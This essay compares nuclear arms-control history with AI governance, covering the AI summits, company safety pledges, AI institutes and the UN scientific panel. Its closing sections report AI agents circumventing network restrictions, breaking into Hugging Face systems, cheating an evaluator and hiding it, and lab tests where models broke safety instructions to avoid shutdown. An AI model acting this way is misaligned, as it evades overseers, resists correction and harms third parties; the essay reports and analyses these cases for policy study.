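In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, exploded with two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of the crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the US Atomic Energy Commission denied that testing harmed people's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. The denials were hard to sustain because scientists in any country could measure the fallout. Estimates of the total harm came much later, including a 2001 US government study that tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths.

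Governments also needed to know whether they could detect cheating. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces the debate over this question, which Western and Soviet experts studied in Geneva in the summer of 1958. The experts agreed that sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris would reveal a test in the atmosphere, and that sound waves would reveal one at sea. A test deep underground would produce only seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake, and the experts had data from just one such explosion. They still expected a network of about 170 monitoring posts to identify 90% of underground tests of 5 kilotons or more. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing that autumn and began to negotiate a complete ban.

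Within months, American scientists were far more pessimistic. New test data suggested that the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Another researcher calculated that a state could hide a test by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern, which might weaken the seismic signal 300-fold. The Americans wanted more on-site inspections as the estimates got worse.

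Romney's figure was badly wrong, as the true number of such earthquakes was about zero. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Better science might have made a complete ban easier to reach, but the US military would still have wanted to go on testing, and Khrushchev would still have regarded inspectors as spies. The Americans lowered their demand from 20 inspections a year to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy would have considered 5. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, then refused to allow any in July 1963.

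Khrushchev suggested leaving out underground tests instead, which removed the need for inspectors. The negotiators then finished in ten days, as Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. The three powers signed the *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* on 5 August. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. It sets up no inspection body. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

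The evidence about fallout and detection had changed little for years before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a limited test ban in 1963, so it cannot explain the timing. Khrushchev had rejected offers of a limited ban from President Eisenhower in April 1959 and from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in September 1961. By 1963 the Cuban crisis had made both sides eager to ease tensions. The Soviet Union had also fallen out with China, which was trying to build a bomb. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would put pressure on China to stop, and the chief American negotiator believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China.

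The treaty greatly reduced fallout, though France and China did not join, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests to win their support, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Kimball and Boese write that public pressure for a complete ban weakened once the most visible tests had stopped. Some underground tests leaked debris across borders, but the superpowers had what the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) calls a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other in public over possible breaches.

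### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, when only three countries had them. France tested its first bomb in 1960. President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The treaty was therefore mostly a response to a forecast, though two more countries had by then acquired the bomb. The superpowers worried more about nuclear weapons spreading to other countries than about their own arms race, and the Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb.

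The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It allows the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 to keep their weapons but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, including what they produce themselves. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

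These terms demanded the least from the states that were hardest to persuade. Almost every country joined anyway, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the treaty may not be the only reason. Fischer thinks countries decide whether to build a bomb based on how they see their own security needs. India, Israel and Pakistan, which felt threatened by their neighbours, never joined. Iraq and North Korea joined but broke their safeguards agreements.

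### From Three Mile Island to Chernobyl

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The reactor building contained nearly all the radiation and nobody was hurt. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended one treaty on reporting nuclear accidents promptly and another on mutual assistance. The agency's board, made up of member governments, rejected both and said guidelines would be enough.

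The accident did speed up the creation of a voluntary system for countries to share reports of safety incidents at power stations so that others can avoid repeating them. The IAEA had wanted such a system for years but had met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential or could embarrass a manufacturer.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The outside world did not learn of it until two days later, after radioactive material had reached Sweden. Governments adopted the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. They moved this fast partly because the IAEA had prepared recommendations on the subject after Three Mile Island.

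Under the convention, a state must give notice if an accident at a civilian or military reactor, or in certain other nuclear activities, releases radioactive material or is likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to, and be potentially significant for the safety of people in another country. The state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where.

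It must then promptly send whatever it knows about these matters, and keep the information up to date:

- the facility involved, the suspected or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release, and how it is likely to behave
- the weather, the results of environmental monitoring, and the protective measures taken or planned outside the site

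The convention does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily. States also do not have to report an accident that threatens only their own people, or a near miss that a plant contains. The Three Mile Island accident might not have met the criteria for mandatory reporting. The convention sets no radiation threshold, no deadline in hours and no penalty, so a government that wants to hide an accident has some room to argue that the duty to report does not apply.

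Governments rejected a treaty after the 1979 accident, which stayed inside one country, but adopted one after the 1986 disaster, which spread across Europe. This contrast is the clearest sign in these cases that evidence of harm can change what governments accept. But the treaty they adopted required almost nothing of a state until it had an accident, and in the 1980s governments again refused to make the IAEA's safety standards for nuclear power stations binding.

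### Is AI like nuclear technology?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the different lessons researchers draw for AI from this history. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the 1946 idea of international control, and others have proposed an AI counterpart to the atomic energy agency.

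One objection to the comparison is that inspectors can weigh and count uranium and plutonium, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Supporters of international control reply that training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. Counting chips would work better for monitoring the building of new models than the use of existing ones. It would also be more disruptive than nuclear controls, because the same chips have many ordinary uses. Zaidi and Dafoe think states can control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little harm to industry.

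They also point out that governments owned and funded early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI and knowledge of it is widespread. The point about knowledge has weakened since they wrote in 2021, at least for frontier models, which only a small number of companies can build. Private ownership makes an agreement harder to carry out, because a government has to regulate companies instead of giving orders to its own laboratories. But private companies also made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and governments still phased those chemicals out.

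Verification is a more serious difficulty. States could ban atmospheric tests without inspectors because every test left traces that other states could detect. Satellites may be able to spot a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is training a dangerous model or running a shopping website. Limits on AI are therefore closer to the ban on underground tests, which was also hard to verify and which the superpowers failed to agree on in 1963.

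The rewards for racing may also last longer with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a further lead in AI would stop being valuable, so rivals may find it harder to accept parity.

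## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have mostly tried to govern AI through short summits that end in declarations with no legal force, a quicker approach than the binding treaties that nuclear powers spent years negotiating. Britain held the first of these summits in November 2023, and three more have followed.

| Summit | Supporters of the main text | US | China | Britain | What governments promised |
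|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | To build a shared understanding of severe risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | To develop shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and the EU | No | Yes | No | To widen access to AI and make it sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | To cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and growth |

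The New Delhi declaration has three times as many supporters as the Bletchley declaration, but the subject has changed. The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, once in the Paris statement and nowhere in the New Delhi declaration. Of these three texts, the United States and China have both endorsed only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations.

### Bletchley Park

Ministers, officials and company executives met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "issues of control", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. The governments were agreeing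 on a forecast, since no such catastrophe had happened.

The declaration makes two main promises. Governments would identify risks that concerned them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own policies to deal with those risks, working with others "as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches might differ. The text sets no limits and no deadlines, apart from a plan to meet again in 2024, so almost any policy would satisfy it. Its value lay in the warning, because China and the United States had signed the same account of the danger and each knew the other had.

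The summit also produced more practical results than its declaration. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. It also lists Britain's new AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up to test advanced models for danger. Four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had still not given the British institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

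### Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met on the second. Leaders from the G7, the EU, Singapore, Australia and South Korea backed a general declaration, as Digital Watch reported in *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024).

The ministers' statement was more specific. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes it as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities would pose severe risks unless mitigated. The examples were a model that meaningfully helps people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. Governments planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

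Sixteen companies made a separate set of promises, and one of them, Zhipu, was Chinese. The text, which the database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), asked each company to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to explain:

- how the company would assess severe risks before and during training, and before release
- at what thresholds it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it had chosen them
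- how it would keep risks below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one

Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies could also change their approach as the science developed, if they gave their reasons publicly.

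### Paris

France and India chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. Its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists priorities such as access for poorer countries, open and trustworthy AI, jobs, and the environment. Nine countries had launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. On safety, the signatories praised the first two summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. The statement does not mention the shared thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

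Counts of the signatories vary. Business Standard reported 58 countries, and Climate Action reported 61. The published list numbers its countries up to 58 but includes Estonia twice. None of the counts includes the United States or Britain.

Britain and the United States seem to have had almost opposite objections. A British government spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American government explained its refusal in less detail, but Vice-President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Stronger language on security might have won Britain over, but more detail on governance would probably have made the text even less attractive to the United States.

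The change of subject began before the American position shifted under President Trump, who took office three weeks before the summit. France, the host, had already planned sessions on work, innovation and culture.

### New Delhi

India held the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country. The declaration appeared a day later than expected. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it. Three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026). The full list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

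Such a varied group could agree on the declaration because it requires so little of them. Under most of its seven headings, governments only "take note" of a voluntary charter, platform or set of principles. The section on secure AI recommends industry-led voluntary measures and says it remains important to understand "potential security aspects".

The companies' promises had also moved away from severe risk. At Seoul, companies had agreed to hold back any model they could not make safe. At New Delhi, leading developers agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that current tests cover poorly. Both would be useful, especially to countries where few people speak English, but neither would stop a dangerous release. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that people in the corridors had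 discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these risks out. Private discussions do less to help countries cooperate than a public text would.

Competition was much more visible. India's electronics minister said the country expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani announced $210 billion of investment between them, though over seven years or more. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, that week. Some policymakers said the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

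### How a summit gets results without legal force

The host of a summit decides whom to invite, and no participant has a formal veto, whereas a single objection can block the Conference on Disarmament. When the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, the others went ahead without them. But a host usually wants many supporters, including the most powerful countries, so it still has a reason to remove anything from the statement that an important guest dislikes.

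A fixed date also puts pressure on attendees. Ministers and chief executives do not want to arrive with nothing to announce, and a promise made at one summit can fall due at the next. This pressure clearly had some effect on the companies. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft released safety frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft.

Inviting companies is useful because they, not governments, build the most capable models. A company can make a promise directly, without waiting for a law in its own country. This let Zhipu join the Seoul commitments even though the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. The only penalty for breaking such a promise is embarrassment, so someone has to check whether companies keep their promises, and the summits have no body to do this.

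The host also sets the agenda, which makes the series energetic but unstable. Britain cared most about severe risk, France about public-interest AI and its own industry, and India about development. A subject can therefore drop off the agenda without any government arguing against it.

### What became of the company pledges

Outside groups have checked whether the companies kept their promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog organisation, reported just after the Paris deadline that most of the sixteen companies had not met every part of it. By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, included frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories and from two other companies, Magic and Nvidia. Of the other six signatories, IBM and Samsung had published related documents that did not fully meet the promise, while Inflection AI,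 Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu had published no framework.

A company can publish a framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect impossible standards.

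The gaps were often in the parts that would make a promise enforceable. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no way to measure them. Most companies also avoided committing to major decisions such as a pause, using phrases like "may consider". Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, although they had promised at Seoul to explain such changes.

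These scores measure companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires. AI risk management is also a young field, whereas aviation had decades of accidents to learn from.

More recent evidence suggests that several companies have retreated from the strongest of the Seoul promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now made pausing depend on what competitors were doing. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but others can easily check changes to published pledges. The index also found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework two years after Seoul, and urged Mistral to publish a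 full one.

The companies' retreat fits the assurance game. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, but only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms they could verify. Under the Seoul commitments, each company was supposed to hold back alone, with no assurance about its rivals.

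The pledges did have one lasting effect, because lawmakers used them. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models by signing a code of practice, which requires a safety framework. California's law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. Legislators might have required frameworks without the pledges, but after making them the companies could hardly argue that writing a framework was impossible.

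### The network of AI institutes

Governments also created public bodies that can test models themselves. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes and similar bodies. The resulting network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China did not belong to the network, whose members were the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

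The network's members have run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model, including in languages other than English. This matters because two governments that measure a danger differently may never agree that a model has reached a threshold.

Several of these bodies then dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the technical work accurately but no longer mentions safety, which is the reason for doing it.

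The institutes, under their new names, have continued to test models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that in May 2026 the American centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers have therefore given governments more of the access they promised at Bletchley, but these agreements are with a national body, and another country's institute cannot rely on them.

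### Plans to reform the series, and the G7 alternative

A month before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) warned that the series could lose its focus. It argued that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems. It also argued that the early summits had benefited from hosts who knew a lot about AI safety, and that later hosts might know less. The thirty researchers who wrote it included several Chinese scholars and two people from Google DeepMind, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

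The main proposal is to split each summit into two tracks. The first would deal with the governance of advanced AI and bring together the leading companies and the countries with major AI capabilities. The second would cover AI's uses in the public interest, with a wider set of countries and an agenda chosen by the host. A host could then pursue its own interests without pushing severe risk off the programme.

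The other reforms would give the series the continuity it lacks. A small permanent staff would work with each host's team. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika", and a committee of first-track countries would maintain an agenda covering several years. Countries would bid to host, and hosts would be chosen two years in advance. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises. The series would also have regular contact with the UN and the network of AI institutes.

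These plans would probably reduce drift, but they have a political drawback. The first-track countries would choose the hosts and the agenda, while many governments came to New Delhi because they wanted more influence over a technology that two countries dominate. Better organisation also cannot make an unwilling government accept limits, and Kratsios's speech gives little reason to think the United States would have used a first track in 2026 to negotiate any.

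The G7 already has some of this structure. It has a small, stable membership, regular ministerial meetings and an established practice of handing work from one host to the next. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began when it led the group in 2023, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Companies can now use a common framework to report publicly on how they follow the code. This reporting is closer to proper follow-up than anything the summits have created.

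Even so, the subject became less of a priority for leaders. France hosted the G7 leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral to a working lunch, where they discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. G7 governments had updated the Hiroshima reporting framework only a month earlier, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention it. The leaders did agree on measures to protect children, including action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Harm to children is already visible, and no government expects to fall behind other countries in AI by acting on it.

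The G7 also leaves out China, so it can't settle whether the two leading AI powers will restrain themselves together. The strongest argument for the summit series is that both powers attend. The series is also fast. Sixteen companies made written promises less than seven months after governments first met, while the partial ban on nuclear tests came nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident.

The gap between summits has since grown from six months to nearly nine, and then to a year. The next summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva, sixteen months after New Delhi. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). AI capabilities changed greatly over the same period, so each summit now has more new developments to address.

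Switzerland has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva summit and put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims. The summit should cost about six million francs, La Télé reported in *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government wants to cover both the benefits of AI and its responsible development. The agenda could therefore include the shared thresholds from Seoul, but the government has not named them among its announced priorities.

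## Scientific panels on AI and the UN Global Dialogue

Besides declarations and company pledges, the AI summits produced a regular scientific report by a group of experts. The UN has since set up a second expert group, which covers a wider subject and has members from every region. Neither group can make rules, so their influence depends on governments believing what they write.

### The International AI Safety Report

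Yoshua Bengio leads the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts contributed to each full edition.

Governments can comment on the report but do not control it. About thirty of them, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated people to an advisory panel that read the drafts. Companies and civil society groups also sent comments. Bengio and the writers then made the final decisions about the text. At the IPCC, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary line by line.

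The writers can therefore work faster, and no government can weaken a finding. But governments can more easily ignore a text they have not approved. The United States took part in the first edition but did not back the second.

The second edition has a narrower scope and focuses more on risks from the most capable models. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio told a session in New Delhi that the rapid rise of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, was a notable change since 2025.

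### How the UN chose its panel

In September 2024, a group of experts advising the UN called for a scientific panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, as reported in The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). That month, governments agreed to create one in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital technology. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments discuss the panel's findings.

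Under the resolution, the UN Secretary-General invites applications and proposes 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints the members for three years. No more than two members can share a nationality or employer, and UN staff cannot serve. More than 2,600 people applied. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel had not yet published any scientific findings, so the objection was to the UN's role in AI. Two American researchers, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined anyway, because members serve as individuals, not as government representatives.

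| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Authors | About 100 experts led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members |
| Last word on the text | Bengio and the writers | The members |
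| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Main audience | Governments at the AI summits | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue |

The panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. At the launch of its first report, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and weaken its ability to provide evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said that leaving out recommendations makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

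Another journalist objected that the IPCC had spent its early decades describing climate change and "it didn't work". Bengio answered that the UN has assigned the search for agreed policies to the Global Dialogue, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel. The climate record partly supports both of them. States had firm evidence for decades without making strong commitments, but nothing suggests that recommendations from the IPCC would have removed the costs that held them back.

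The mandate also excludes military AI. The panel has interpreted this exclusion strictly, leaving out even the military side of chemical and biological misuse, so it cannot assess the uses of AI that rival governments may fear most.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

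Computing power is so concentrated that few countries could stop or slow frontier AI development. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models.

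The supply chain is even more concentrated. At several stages, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. The report's examples are ASML in machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips and Nvidia in designing them. CFC production was similarly concentrated, but the two countries best placed to restrain AI would also give up the most by doing so.

According to the report, the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. METR, which tracks this measure, defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. If agents can handle one-hour tasks today, in a year they could handle tasks of about three hours and twenty minutes at the slower rate, or eight hours at the faster rate. These are software and research tasks, so agents may not be improving as quickly at other work.

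Such reports go out of date quickly. The panel noted that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November 2026, four months after the report came out, Anthropic announced a score of 74% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools during the test.

The short schedule also seems to have led to some careless summarising. The executive summary says that automated chemistry laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold, but the body of the report claims only a tenfold increase in the data they produce, which is a much weaker result. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body gives a figure of roughly 60%, compared with 1940 and only for the United States. These errors do not affect the main findings on risk, but many ministers will read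 only the summary.

### Harm already documented and harm only inferred

The report treats some harms as present facts and others as possible outcomes. For several subjects it has evidence of both kinds.

| Subject | What has been observed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse material | Over 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse assessed by one watchdog in 2025 | The full scale of the problem |
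| Chatbots and mental health | Severe incidents, including deaths, after conversations with chatbots | How far the chatbots caused them |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals using AI to assist attacks, and models finding software flaws that people had missed for decades | How much damage attacks on critical infrastructure could do |
| Jobs | A relative fall of about 15% in employment among young Americans in exposed occupations, but almost no effect in Denmark | The effect on whole economies |
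| Biological weapons | Studies in which AI lowers the expertise needed | Whether this could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Loss of control | Laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down | Whether more capable systems could escape human control |

The evidence in the middle column varies in strength. AI-generated abuse images clearly exist, because investigators can count them. The link between chatbots and suicides is less certain. The executive summary mentions "documented deaths", but the detailed chapters rely partly on lawsuits which allege that chatbots contributed to them. In one case, described in testimony to the US Congress, a chatbot encouraged a 14-year-old boy to "come home" to it shortly before he killed himself. A court may still have to decide how much the chatbot's messages contributed to his death.

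The most severe harms have the least direct evidence. The report says the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. These are inferences from laboratory results, the speed of progress and the lack of reliable methods of control. Governments also lacked proof of global harm when they negotiated the Montreal Protocol, but scientists could estimate how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy, and there is no comparable calculation for loss of control of AI.

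Also, the harms with the best evidence are not always the ones that most need a treaty. The G7 has already agreed on measures to protect children, while the case for limits on frontier models depends mostly on the right-hand column.

### The evidence dilemma

The preliminary report says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" and cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The term appeared in the first full edition, in January 2025, which warned that early measures might prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared.

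The underlying problem is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but its effects are hard to foresee at that stage. By the time people understand the effects, the technology is so widely used that changing it is slow and expensive.

The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. In two years, the length of the tasks agents can complete grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months, and 64-fold if it doubles every four. A careful study may therefore describe systems that companies have already replaced with far more capable ones. Bengio suggested that economic institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had earned their reputations by waiting for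 strong evidence, and that this habit might not suit AI.

A government can have good reason to act without proof. Suppose an early measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage that no later measure could prevent. The measure is worth taking if the chance of that damage is above 5%. If a later measure would work as well, the government can wait and learn more. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest when the measure is inexpensive, as with the ozone treaty, and the damage would be irreversible. A long halt to frontier AI could cost far more, so a government would need either better evidence or a greater fear of catastrophe to impose one.

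Some companies have already faced this kind of choice. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models, although they had no proof of harm, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological weapons.

The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and mostly suggests ways to get evidence sooner. Researchers could build tests that imitate real work, look inside models for signs of dishonesty and track how systems behave after release. Governments could expand the reporting of AI incidents, as they have for accidents in other dangerous industries. These methods would shorten the wait for evidence of harms that arrive gradually or give some warning, but they would help much less with a disaster that came without smaller incidents first.

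### The brief on AI agents

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief describes the break-in as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a possible route to loss of control.

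The brief draws on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research on misaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals conflict with what people intended. The two companies know most about what happened, but they have reputations to protect. The wider research helps show whether the case was isolated.

The panel separated what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. It found that agents had got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without any person directing the individual steps. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Both decisions were justified, because one contained incident cannot show how often more serious ones will happen.

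The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), was more dramatic. In it, Bengio said that three long-predicted conditions had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a broad conclusion to draw mainly from one case, although the panel says other observations of misaligned goals support its concern.

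Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this interpretation. They ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated agents as a new kind of danger. In their view, OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and did not enforce its rules well, so harmful shortcuts were a predictable result rather than a system failure. They think calling this misalignment moves the blame from the company to the model.

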